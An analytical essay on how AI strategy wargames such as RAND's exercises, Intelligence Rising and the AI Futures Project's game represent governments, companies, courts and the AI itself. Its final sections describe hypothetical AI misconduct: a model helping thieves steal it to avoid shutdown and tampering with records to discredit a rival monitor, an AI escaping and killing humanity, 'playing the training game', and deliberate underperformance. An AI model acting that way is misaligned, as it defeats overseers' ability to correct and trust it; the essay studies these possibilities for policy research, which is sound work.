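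The officials in Robot Insurgency thought about the economy mainly as something their own emergency measures might damage, and they asked for estimates of the side effects. In that framing, workers and businesses are affected by decisions but make none. Running the game again with players representing a carmaker, an electricity company and a union would show whether the framing came from the roles or from the crisis.

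RAND itself has published a separate reason to think that government-only games leave out actors who matter. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) argues that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks of transformative AI in time. Private firms do most of the frontier research and deployment, technical progress is faster than regulation, and most of the effects occur outside the state's direct control. If that's right, a game played only by officials leaves out most of the people who could act first.

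Cibralic and colleagues base their framework on a literature review, interviews and five RAND exercises, so no particular part of it can be attributed to the exercises. They identify three roles for actors outside government: managing risks while developing and deploying AI, rewarding safety through markets, and keeping society stable. Large customers, investors and insurers could, for example, demand safety measures before they buy, invest or insure, which gives them a power over AI companies that no Principals Committee has.

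Yet all three roles are ways of helping. The framework asks how these groups can reduce risk, so it has unions planning for workforce transitions and community organisations building resilience to shocks. But a union can also call a strike at a data centre, and an insurer can cancel its policies during a crisis. Role briefs that mention only the helpful options would include business and civil society in the game but leave out much of what makes their absence a problem.

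### Courts and legislatures

Players in Two Moonshots made several recommendations that would eventually need someone else's agreement, but no player had the job of objecting on behalf of Congress or the courts. Large-scale federal investment requires money from Congress, and a President can relax energy rules only so far without changing the law. Players who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the usual government processes that exist partly to let other people object.

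A real dispute from 2026 offers a check on games that contain only companies and executives. Anthropic asked for assurances that the US government would not use its AI model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026), and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, and the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk (both rulings are described in Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Anthropic asked the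 full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

One of the twelve recurring storylines in Intelligence Rising is that the US government and companies bargain over autonomous weapons, so four teams were enough to anticipate the dispute. But in the game, two bargaining teams have to settle the matter between themselves, or one has to force an outcome. Anthropic could refuse, accept the punishment and ask a judge to undo it. A company with that option has less reason to give in, and a government that expects a lawsuit may choose a different punishment, so the courts can affect the bargaining before anybody files a case.

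How much detail the courts need depends on how much time a round represents. In Intelligence Rising, a round represents two years, and both rulings would fit easily into one. Resolving the whole dispute with a single contest of "soft power" is therefore defensible, although it would produce one winner, whereas each side in the real dispute won a ruling. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, a round represents a few months, so a ruling might arrive one or two rounds after the designation, and both sides would have to plan without knowing the result. A facilitator could reproduce most of that uncertainty with a delayed die roll, without adding a player.

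The case is weaker evidence that courts can restrain a government. A game in which the Pentagon got its way would have been wrong about one designation and, as of mid-November, right about the other. Courts therefore pass the test, because they could have changed the outcome and in one case did, but the dispute gives no reason to write a judge's role brief so that companies usually win.

Wargame designers can include courts and civil society, as some exercises unrelated to AI have done. *It is time to start war gaming for AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes an account of five exercises on American politics. They simulated how authoritarian parts of Donald Trump's agenda, if he won the election, might fare against lawful efforts to stop abuses of power. Participants represented Congress, the judiciary, state and local governments, the news media and parts of civil society,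 alongside cabinet secretaries and the military chain of command. Among the participants were former governors, former state attorneys general and former members of the House and Senate.

Those organisers had little choice, since a game about checks on presidential power needs players who can impose them. The five exercises also needed many people, with 175 participants in total, an average of 35 each, compared with ten to 16 in a typical RAND game. An AI game in which a president nationalises a company or orders a nationwide shutdown raises some of the same questions about lawful authority, usually with fewer than half as many people.

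### Governments outside Washington and Beijing

Most countries have neither a leading AI company nor control over one, and their officials have begun to run their own exercises. On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and Canada's Privy Council Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister and Cabinet, held a full-day scenarios workshop in Ottawa. The roughly 30 participants included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry. They discussed possible futures rather than facing the consequences of their own moves, as they would in a wargame, but the workshop is still useful because it shows the same problem from another country's perspective.

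*AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) describes five situations that the workshop considered for 2030. In the mildest, AI stalls at about its current level. In another, AI is more advanced but still short of human level, and society is vulnerable to misuse and disruption. The other three involve superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In one of these, two or more rivals each control such a system; in another, a single actor controls the only one; and in the last, nobody controls it.

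Point of view affects how people see the danger of a single winner. In Two Moonshots, players debated how it would endanger the United States if China reached AGI before an American firm did. In the Ottawa scenarios, one actor with the only controllable superintelligence creates a risk of global tyranny, whichever country it is. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend checks on power within companies, within countries and globally, so that no single country can take control. American officials could have suggested the same checks, but advisers to a US President have an obvious reason to make exceptions for the United States.

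The workshop also led to the advice that, if the leading AI powers refuse to cooperate, other governments should start building the foundations of agreements that those powers could join later. A game with only American and Chinese teams would be unlikely to produce this advice, and Intelligence Rising has no team that could act on it.

This evidence is also limited, because the organisers wrote the scenarios in advance and sent participants a background paper, and the report's main messages draw on published literature as well as the discussion. CIGI's Global AI Risks Initiative exists to advance international governance, so a recommendation in favour of such governance is unsurprising. The Ottawa scenarios also represent the major players crudely. One of their three main variables is the number of frontier developers and the distance between them, which reduces OpenAI, Google, the United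 States and China to a single setting. The workshop could not explore whether any of them would join an agreement that Canada had prepared.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota themselves seem to accept that smaller states have limited power. They write that avoiding the worst risks will probably require cooperation among all the governments with jurisdiction over the most advanced AI companies. Few governments have that jurisdiction. Intelligence Rising's designers similarly found that extra teams without AI research or authority over it rarely changed a game.

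A few countries are exceptions because they control something the leaders need. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines used to print the most advanced chips, so the Netherlands could block or delay the growth of computing power in a way that most larger economies couldn't. Dutch officials took part in one of the three AI exercises that Shamir and colleagues report on. RAND Europe developed all three with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. But the scenario for the Dutch exercise was a wave of cybercrime, so it didn't test the country's most important source of leverage.

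Exercises like these let smaller states rehearse their own decisions, while the American and Chinese teams practise in separate games. In both kinds of game, a single Cabinet or team usually speaks for the whole country. To test whether a smaller state can change the course of an AI race, a designer needs to put it in the same game as the larger ones and write its actual leverage into the rules. A generic "Europe" that can only make speeches would have little effect, mostly because the rules give it no other way to act.

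### The case for a small cast

Designers have a good practical reply to most of this, which is that every additional team takes time and attention. Four teams can hold private talks in six different pairs, five teams in ten, and eight teams in 28. A session of Intelligence Rising that lasts four to five hours and covers five to seven rounds leaves about 35 minutes to an hour per round, including research, negotiations and the facilitator's rulings. With two policy actions per team, a fifth team also raises the number of rulings per round from eight to ten, giving the facilitator more chances to be inconsistent.

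RAND's games have even less time to spare. Ten to 16 people in a two-hour game get about eight to twelve minutes each, less once briefings are counted. RAND advertises the games as "portable, time-efficient tools", and Smith and colleagues kept them light so that busy officials could take part and many different groups could play the same scenario. They wanted a wide range of participants because nobody knows which kinds of expertise AGI will require. A game with seats for courts, carmakers and allies might take a full day, and far fewer people as senior as former deputy secretaries would attend.

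Variety among the players can make up for some missing roles. A former company head playing the Commerce Secretary can point out what a company's lawyers would say. But with no company to protect in the game, that player will probably raise the objection once and move on. If the roles are the same dozen government posts, the game still produces advice to a President, whoever plays them.

Leaving these actors out may suit a narrow question. Girven says the aim is to find out which decisions, capabilities and playbooks might be needed. If the question is whether senior officials know which systems they would want to shut down first, adding a union or a judge would waste time, because neither could change the answer. The four Robot Insurgency groups didn't know, and fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors, which answers the question fairly well.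 But the same cast can't support a claim that the shutdown would work, because that would require someone to play the companies that own the switches and be free to refuse.

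## Treating a country or an industry as one player

A designer who includes companies in a wargame must decide how many roles to give them. A single "industry" role saves time, but a carmaker, an electricity company and an AI lab would then have to share one position on a nationwide shutdown. This is the problem of aggregation. Common forms are one team for a government, one or two companies for an industry, and a single stability score for all of society. If someone plays the AI, the designer must also decide how many AI factions there are.

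Readers can easily overlook aggregation, even if they check the actor list and see that nobody played Congress. When "the United States" signs a treaty in a game, the name suggests that the whole country agreed, although two or three people at one table made the decision. Analysts also describe countries as single players. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) identifies the parties to a race as "presumably the United States and China", which leaves out any company with aims of its own.

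### Governments as organisations

Political scientists have criticised this shorthand since the Cold War. Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, observed that most analysts explained foreign policy as though a nation were one rational person. To explain why the Soviet Union placed missiles in Cuba, for example, they looked for a goal that would have made this a sensible choice. Allison objected that the maker of policy is "a conglomerate of large organizations and political actors". He proposed two other explanations of what a government does, one based on the routines of its organisations, such as an air force or an intelligence agency, and one based on bargaining among senior officials who share power and disagree.

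Allison compares the problem to watching chess on a screen that shows only the moves. At first, a viewer would assume that one person was moving the pieces according to a plan. After several games, the viewer might notice odd moves, such as one that loses Black a knight and achieves nothing except giving a rook a more important role. The viewer might then suspect that several people with separate aims control the black pieces.

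The Cuban missile crisis offers real examples of how agencies within a government shape its decisions. On 4 October 1962, American officials decided to send a spy plane over western Cuba, but the first successful flight came ten days later. The State Department feared the consequences of losing a plane and pressed for safer alternatives, while the Air Force and the CIA argued about whose pilots should fly. After the flight found missiles, President Kennedy and most of his advisers at first liked the idea of an air strike limited to the missiles. The Air Force would not promise that it would work, and its plan involved as many as 500 sorties, because its planners classed the missiles as mobile. Civilian experts then found that moving and reassembling them took six days, and a limited strike became a serious option again in the second week of the crisis.

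In a wargame, a single US team would order the U-2 flight over Cuba and see the photographs in the same turn. It would also choose from any options its players could think of, whereas Kennedy chose from options that the Air Force and the Navy had already shaped. RAND's games reproduce the bargaining among officials, but the organisers write the courses of action, so no department can quietly drop an option it dislikes.

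Allison's alternatives are more useful for questioning a wargame's design than for predicting what a government will do. *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Bernstein's review of the revised edition of the book that grew out of Allison's work, argues that the book fails to explain the crisis and leaves some of the first edition's conceptual problems unresolved.

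### Agreements that fail at home

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, applies a similar criticism to negotiations. A national leader negotiates at two tables, one with foreign leaders and the other with legislators, government agencies, interest groups and the leader's own political advisers. Putnam calls the decision at the home table "ratification", whether it is a Senate vote or something informal, such as trade unions refusing to cooperate with an austerity programme. A country's "win-set" is the set of all agreements that would get enough support at home. Two countries can make a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

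Most AI strategy wargames include negotiations between countries but not within them, so they can show a government choosing to break an agreement but not one failing to get it approved at home. In Intelligence Rising, when teams agree to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI together, the facilitator may secretly ask each team whether it will comply or try to defect. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that at least one team usually defects. Putnam would call this voluntary defection, because the team could have kept its word. Defection is involuntary when a leader means to comply but can't win approval at home, as when American negotiators in the Kennedy Round of trade talks agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price and Congress failed to ratify the agreement.

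Cheating and being unable to deliver call for different remedies. Inspections deter cheating, but they don't help a president who lacks the Senate's support and needs a deal with different terms. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recommend binding agreements with robust technical verification. This is sensible advice, but it is also what one would expect from a game in which governments can cheat but are always able to deliver what they promised, unless a new president abandons the agreement.

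A team that doesn't need approval at home for a deal also loses a bargaining tool. While negotiating the Panama Canal Treaty, the US Secretary of State warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the result. Putnam argues that a negotiator can refuse a concession more credibly when few agreements would win approval at home, although if both sides are this constrained, there may be no deal that both can accept. An American player can give the same warning in a game without a Senate, but the other players know that the deal doesn't need a Senate vote.

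Divisions within a country can also make international agreement easier. At the 1978 Bonn summit, Germany agreed to stimulate its economy, Japan pledged new efforts to reach 7% growth and the United States promised to free domestic oil prices. Putnam found that a powerful minority within each government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, and that foreign pressure helped it win. Similarly, some Chinese officials might privately welcome an American demand for AI safety testing, but a game that represents China as a single team leaves them out unless a player thinks to invent them.

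### What merging does to the odds

Suppose a state has three factions, such as the political leadership, the military and the economic ministries, and each independently accepts a pause in AI development with probability 0.6. If a single player represents all three and accepts with that same probability, the state accepts 60% of the time. If the factions decide by majority rule, the state accepts when all three agree (0.6³ = 0.216) or exactly two do (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), which makes 64.8%. If every faction has a veto, the state accepts only 21.6% of the time. A treaty between two such states needs both to accept, so if they decide independently, the three probabilities fall to about 36%, 42% and 5%.

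In the last two columns of the table, the three factions within each state do not always decide independently. Half of the time, a common influence leads all three to the same decision, with a 60% chance of acceptance. The rest of the time, they decide separately, as before.

| How the state decides | One state accepts, independent factions | Both states accept | One state accepts, half-shared views | Both states accept |
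|---|---|---|---|---|
| As one mind | 60% | 36% | 60% | 36% |
| By majority | 64.8% | 42% | 62.4% | 39% |
| All three must agree | 21.6% | 4.7% | 40.8% | 17% |

Merging the factions distorts the result only slightly if a majority decides, but if each faction has a veto, merging them makes a treaty look more than seven times as likely as it is. Majority rule also exaggerates whichever way the factions lean. If each had accepted with probability 0.4, the state would have accepted only 35% of the time.

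Real factions rarely decide independently, because they read the same intelligence and answer to the same leader. When factions have vetoes, the chance of a treaty rises from under 5% with independent views to 17% with half-shared views. With fully shared views, the chance is 36% under all three rules, so a single role represents the factions perfectly. It is therefore more important for the designer to know who can block the decision and how often those people would disagree than to know how many factions there are.

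The two states' views can also be correlated. An AI accident that frightened both governments could raise the chance of a treaty from 36% towards 60%, even if each state is treated as a single player. If each government tended to want the treaty when the other thought it a bad deal, the chance could fall as low as 20%.

A pause also has to last, and anyone who can build the technology can break it, which gives each company something close to a veto. If five companies each have an independent 90% chance of keeping to the pause, all five will do so only 59% of the time. A single company representing the whole industry would keep to it 90% of the time.

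These sums assume a single deal that each faction can only accept or refuse. Putnam gives an example with two deals, A and B. Suppose that 45% of the people who matter at home would accept only A, 45% would accept only B, and 10% would accept either. Each deal then has 55% support, so the negotiator could get either one approved. In a more united country, where 90% would accept only A and 10% would accept either, B would fail with 10% support. A foreign power that insists on B can therefore reach agreement with the divided country but not with the united one. Treating a divided country as one player can make cooperation look too hard as well as too easy.

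### Counting the teams in a race

The number of teams may also affect how much risk each of them takes. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

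Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When the parameter µ is large, skill usually decides the race, but when it is small, a team can easily get ahead by cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. The simplest case is one where nobody knows any team's capability, including their own:

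1. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ.
2. Winning, rather than letting an equally careful rival win, is worth *s* × *e*. The expected gain is therefore ε*se*/µ.
3. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it now faces an extra risk ε of disaster. The expected cost is ε/*n*.
4. Gain and cost are equal when *s* = µ/(*en*). If that comes to 1 or more, the teams choose complete safety.

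The probability of disaster is then 1 − µ/(*en*), which rises with the number of teams. With more competitors, a team's own haste is less likely to cause the disaster, so the team has less reason to be careful, while the benefit of cutting corners stays the same. The table gives the risk for µ = 1 and *e* = 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 67% | 80% |
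| Only its own capability | 67% | 75% | 83% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 75% | 83% |

A team with no competitors can take full precautions. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage groups to merge. A wargame designer who lets one company represent five has in effect merged them, so the industry may behave quite responsibly in the game because the design removed the competition between those companies.

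Information raises the risk in these examples. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners on safety in the hope of winning. If every team knows everyone's capabilities, the strongest team always wins, and the smaller that team's lead over the runner-up, the more dangerous the race. That helps to explain why *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* finds that revealing rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects. It makes close races more dangerous, but states that discover a wide gap compete less.

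The results depend heavily on the assumptions. With µ still at 1 and no information, halving enmity to 0.5 removes the risk for two teams but only lowers it to 60% for five. Adding teams can even make the race safer. If each team knows only its own capability, enmity is 0.5 and µ is 5, the formula gives a 3% risk for two teams and about 1.3% for five. Only weak teams cut corners here, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

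The model also assumes that each added team has the same chance of being highly capable as the existing ones, but splitting Microsoft into five companies would not make each of them as capable as Microsoft. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out another assumption, that a disaster hurts all teams equally.

The race also happens only once, so no team can respond to another's restraint. Models in which the race unfolds over time reach different conclusions. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two profit-seeking firms can sometimes pace themselves without government help. The leader pauses once it is too far ahead of safety research, and waits for either that research or its rival to catch up. But the firms may also race, even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI can. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the catastrophe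 would hit both sides, so it doesn't affect their decisions about when to move, and fear of being overtaken keeps them both racing.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, shows that the effect of adding labs to a race depends on where the danger comes from. If the industry's total danger at a given research effort stays the same regardless of the number of labs, each additional lab makes the others race harder, because each bears a smaller share of the danger it adds. If every lab brings its own danger, labs may slow down as others join, though total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

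Gan's model also indicates what a single "AI industry" player would want. In the model, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They would take 69 months under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% are inputs borrowed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so the size of the gap should not be taken too literally. But a player who represents the whole industry has roughly the labs' joint interests, which favour the common rule, and has no rival lab to worry about.

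People may not act as the equations predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player one and a half steps instead of one and paid more, but it increased that player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Unsafe choices were no less common in the 90% group than in the 60% group. Participants were clearly more likely to choose unsafe development right after their opponent did. Falling behind seemed to have a similar effect, but despite the paper's title, the statistical support for this is weaker because it depends on whether the analysis includes each participant's first choice.

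The experiment always had two players, and each player's risk fell only on that player, so it can't show how a third competitor would affect a shared danger. Its result also fits poorly with *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model in which a moderately hostile state that is behind holds back from risky technology until it catches up. Still, if much of the pressure comes from watching a rival take risks, treating an industry's companies as one player removes a good part of that pressure.

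### China as one actor in Intelligence Rising

Players sometimes merge actors that the designer has kept separate. In Intelligence Rising, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the Chinese government team and the Tencent or Baidu team effectively acted as one. The two teams spent most of their turns planning together around the same table, although nobody had told them to.

The American side was much less united. The government team spent the early turns trying to win over the technology companies, and often had to offer concessions such as favourable regulation. American companies hid their actions from their government much more often than Chinese companies secretly broke commitments to theirs. In one example, Microsoft signed a treaty promising not to advance the most capable AI until the safety research was complete, but secretly continued. When the US government and the companies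 formed partnerships, the companies often kept the final say over deploying the most advanced AI, while the state provided military protection.

These players may have recognised a real difference between the two systems. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that the Chinese state interferes with private firms more often and that the firms represent its interests. In November 2020, for instance, Chinese regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, an affiliate of Alibaba, two days before trading was due to begin. A player who knows about such interventions has good reason to keep Tencent close to Beijing.

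But in the same event, a company's plans differed enough from the state's that regulators stepped in. The players were mostly from Europe and the United States, and may know a lot about disputes between the US government and Silicon Valley but very little about those between the Chinese government and companies such as Tencent. If so, they would portray American companies as in conflict with their government and Chinese companies as sharing their government's aims. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that many players were less comfortable in Chinese roles, and they doubt that players' confidence indicates accuracy even in Western roles.

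The extra checks on American nationalisation probably contributed too, because they gave an American company more to gain from resisting its government than a Chinese company had. All the teams could act in secret, so that option doesn't explain the difference in deception.

Putnam found the same asymmetry in an earlier model of superpower relations by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, in which the Soviet leadership faced no constraints at home while the US president cared almost entirely about domestic popularity. Putnam stresses that ratification need not be democratic, and gives the example of Japan's military, which had a special role in approving the London Naval Treaty in 1930. China's domestic players could likewise include the army, ministries, provincial governments and technology companies, even though none of them has to win an election.

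The two countries plausibly differ in how closely their governments and companies act together, and the players probably got the direction of that difference right. But the games are poor evidence that the Chinese state and its companies would act as one, because most of the games had similar groups of players with similar ideas, and nobody had the job of representing a disagreement in Beijing.

The facilitators drew conclusions from how players portrayed China. They write that China was generally more successful internally in working towards safe AI, largely because its companies were easier to nationalise. They also say that years of running the game have made them more accepting of China "winning" an AI race, especially if an agreement protects the autonomy of Western states. One reason they give is that players portrayed China as at least as diligent about safety as the United States.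 The ideas that a mostly Western group of players had about China therefore seem to have changed the opinions of people who advise on AI policy.

### Society as a score

Intelligence Rising takes this simplification furthest with the public, which it reduces to a single global stability score. The facilitators attribute the score's usual decline to unaddressed harms from AI and hostile actions between the United States and China. A wave of layoffs and a blockade of Taiwan can thus lower the same number, although they call for different responses. The facilitator can explain which one happened, but the score has no interests, so it can't reward a government that acts early or refuse to use a dangerous product. A single score can also hide divisions within society, because it could stay level if gains for one half offset unrest in the other.

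American voters get slightly more detail. A die roll decides each US election and takes account of circumstances such as unemployment, foreign interference and the state of the economy. Players on the US team sometimes use their scarce actions purely to improve their party's chances, especially in the turn before an election, so the roll is enough to give them something like Putnam's home table.

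The die is much less useful for learning about voters. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that AI became the decisive issue in a presidential election in only a few games, and only near the end. They take this as a sign that populations, like governments, are slow to adapt. But nobody in those games played a voter, and the facilitator decided which circumstances counted in the roll. The slowness may be realistic, but it came from the facilitators and from players imagining how other people would vote.

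### When one role is enough

Treating a country as one player has a respectable defence, and Allison makes part of it. He calls treating nations as rational individuals "a productive shorthand" that reduces an unmanageable amount of activity to something an analyst can work with. Thomas Schelling's argument about nuclear deterrence is a good example. If each side could still retaliate after being hit, neither has a reason to strike first. The argument treats each government as a single mind, but it assumes only that the government prefers to survive. The army, the treasury and the foreign ministry presumably share that preference, so merging them into one player doesn't change the conclusion.

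Governments sometimes act as one even on more contested questions. Putnam cites a study of international crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found that top decision makers were divided in half of their cases. That is a strong argument against assuming unity, but a single role would have been reasonable in the other half. Snyder and Diesing thought that understanding internal bargaining significantly improved predictions, especially about the least each side would accept. Including internal bargaining therefore matters more in a game about whether two countries can find acceptable terms than in one about whether they understand each other's warnings.

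Domestic factions don't always constrain leaders, either. *The Ratification Premium*, a study of arms control, cites research on how even democratic leaders get around domestic constraints, for example by making deals with other elites. *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations* (Milne, 2011) uses archival research on the Vietnam War talks to challenge Putnam's theory. A designer who gave every faction a veto could easily make agreement look harder than it is. Players whose only job is to represent a faction may also raise disagreements that the real officials would have settled informally.

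Designers have simpler options than a full cast. They can put two characters on each team, as in the 2020 version of Intelligence Rising, which allows for some internal conflict without adding teams. If the game is meant to test whether a treaty would survive at home, the team that signs it could roll dice for ratification afterwards, with worse odds the more it has conceded. China's team should have to roll too, although it needs to satisfy different people, and outsiders know less about them.

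## Representing the AI itself

An advanced AI is harder to represent with a die roll than a Senate vote, which has two possible results and in which senators usually say in advance which one they want. An AI with goals of its own might bargain with a government, mislead the company that trained it or choose which side to help. Researchers disagree about whether a real system would do any of this, but a wargame designer can't stay neutral, because the rules have to specify whether the AI makes its own choices.

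Designers have used or proposed five representations, and some games combine them.

| How the AI appears | Example | Findings it allows | Findings it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A resource that others own | Research progress in Intelligence Rising | Who builds AI, steals it, shares it or pays for safety research | Any choice by the AI, such as refusing work or helping a thief |
| A dice roll for safety | The check when a team in Intelligence Rising deploys its most advanced AI | Accidents, and how much risk teams accept | Bargaining, persuasion and deception by the AI |
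| A scripted event | RAND's Robot Insurgency | How people respond to a particular attack | How the AI would adapt to their response |
| A human player with goals | The AI Futures Project's exercise | Bargaining, deception, alliances, misplaced trust | Plans that no human would think of |
| A language model | The AI Futures Project's proposed online game | How that model behaves in that setting, over many runs | How a much more capable model would behave |

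### A resource and a safety roll

Avin and colleagues list no AI among the roles from the free-form years of Intelligence Rising. The AI appeared instead in the facilitator's description of the world. One game ended in 2035 with 17.1% unemployment, a universal basic income and newspaper reports that someone had built AGI, which the players could argue about but couldn't question. The fictional sources rated its safety at anywhere from 25% to 75%.

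The later rules treat AI in much the same way, as something teams develop, hide, share and steal. The facilitators say that one of the most common events in all their games was the theft of research secrets or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. These thefts help show how states might fight over AI, but only the owner and the thief act in them, not the AI itself.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a written scenario from the AI Futures Project, shows what a wargame could gain by treating the AI as a separate actor. In the scenario, an American model called Agent-4 does much of its company's cybersecurity work. Agent-4 thinks the company may shut it down, so when Chinese hackers next try to steal it, it lets them succeed and covers the tracks. In Intelligence Rising, the same theft would be a contest of cyber power between China and an American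 company. The losing team would conclude that it needed better defences against outsiders, and could not discover that the model had helped the thieves.

Intelligence Rising represents the AI's own behaviour mainly through a safety check, a roll that a team makes when it deploys the most advanced AI in the game. Completed safety research improves the odds of passing. Each deploying team rolls separately, and the story ends badly if any of the systems is unsafe. If each system had an 80% chance of being safe, for example, the world would survive 64% of the time with two deploying teams (0.8²) and about 51% of the time with three (0.8³).

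These figures hold only if each system's safety is independent of the others'. Companies that use the same training methods might succeed or fail together, which would keep the chance with three teams closer to 80%. Separate rolls also can't represent what the AIs might do to each other. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the US government orders Agent-4 and a rival model, Elara-3, to test each other. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is working against its developers. But Agent-4 has already tampered with its own records, and it casts enough doubt on Elara-3 that the human experts can't tell which to believe.

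TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes an Intelligence Rising session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. In one turn, when human-level AI was within reach, no team spent anything on safety research, and the moderator warned that a catastrophe was now only a matter of time. In the game's 2027, one team deployed a powerful model without being sure it was safe. The model improved itself, escaped through security holes and killed everyone with nanotechnology.

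Nobody played the AI, so nobody had to decide why it would kill people or whether it would accept a lesser outcome. TIME points out that the rules incorporate the designers' view that very powerful AI will arrive soon and will probably be dangerous. The session is decent evidence that these 12 people neglected safety when they feared a rival, but human extinction came from the rules and the moderator's narration. This limitation may not matter much for teaching. Ross Gruetzemacher, who moderated, wanted players to leave with "a more visceral sense of how fast things can go catastrophically wrong".

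A safety roll takes seconds and doesn't depend on how well anyone plays the AI. It also makes players weigh speed against a known risk, much as the teams do in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. But it leaves out the AI's behaviour before the roll. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI (2026)* recounts the researcher Ajeya Cotra's argument that a model that understands its own situation might "play the training game", doing whatever earns approval in training without sharing its developers' intentions. A bad roll can represent the resulting disaster. But the players never see the months of good behaviour that would have persuaded them to deploy the model, so the game can't show whether they would have been fooled.

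### The silent attacker in Robot Insurgency

In all four runs of RAND's scripted Robot Insurgency game in 2025, players spent part of the first turn arguing about who had carried out the cyberattack, because the answer determined what they wanted from China:

- If China was responsible, players considered the attack an act of war. They wanted an assertive response that would forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
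- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it.
- If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks before it spread.

Smith and colleagues report that players thought the United States could not both mobilise against China around Taiwan and ask for China's close cooperation against an AI.

The script guaranteed that attribution would come up, but not that the best responses would conflict. Players could have concluded that the same measures would work whoever the attacker was. They did identify a few measures like this, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised, but they still thought a decisive response required knowing the attacker. The conflict is therefore a finding about how these players reason, and it is fairly robust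 because it doesn't depend on how a rogue AI would behave.

The results of the second turn depend more on how the game represents the AI. The AI agents behind the attack have no known motives and never communicate. Players had to guess at their goals, and asked for a better understanding of a rogue AI's motivations so that they could communicate with it. In all four runs they also wanted to strike back, with ideas ranging from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. But players had no one to threaten or negotiate with, so the runs can't show whether officials would negotiate with an AI, or what they would give up.

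The AI's silence probably also makes cooperation with China look easier, because an attacker that never speaks can't offer Beijing a separate deal. A player in the role might have announced in the first turn that the Chinese army had ordered the attack. The AI's greatest advantage would then have been that the responses to a Chinese attack and to an AI attack are incompatible. Smith and colleagues suggest giving players in future runs a way to attribute the attack quickly. That would be a good test of how far attribution settles the argument, at least against an AI that doesn't plant false evidence.

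There is still a good case for scripting the AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control (2026)* argues that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because enough disruption can take away things they depend on, such as a reliable food supply. All four RAND groups thought the rogue agents had probably compromised critical infrastructure, and they wanted backup systems for sectors such as finance, food and health care. The agents' reasons make little difference to planning those backups. The script becomes a problem when somebody uses the game to draw conclusions about deterring an AI or dividing it from its human allies.

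### A person who plays the AI

In the AI Futures Project's exercise, the person playing the AI draws its goals from a distribution. Some goals are aligned, meaning the AI wants what its developers intended. Others are misaligned, and some are combinations, like those of Adler's self-preserving AI.

When a wargame draws the AI's alignment at random, the odds of the draw affect how many games end in a takeover. Suppose an aligned AI never takes over and a misaligned AI succeeds in 80% of its games. Then 56% of all games end in a takeover if 70% of draws are misaligned, but only 24% do if 30% are, even though the players behave the same way in both cases. Organisers should therefore report results separately for each kind of draw, so that readers can distinguish the effect of play from the effect of the draw.

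The draw also lets players wrongly distrust an AI that deserves trust, which can't happen when the AI is always scripted as hostile. In one game the Western AI was aligned, but the other players didn't know it. Whenever its owners tried to bring out its full abilities, it announced that it was deliberately underperforming. They were horrified and assumed that it was misaligned. After the game, its player explained that the AI had been trying to ensure a smooth transition.

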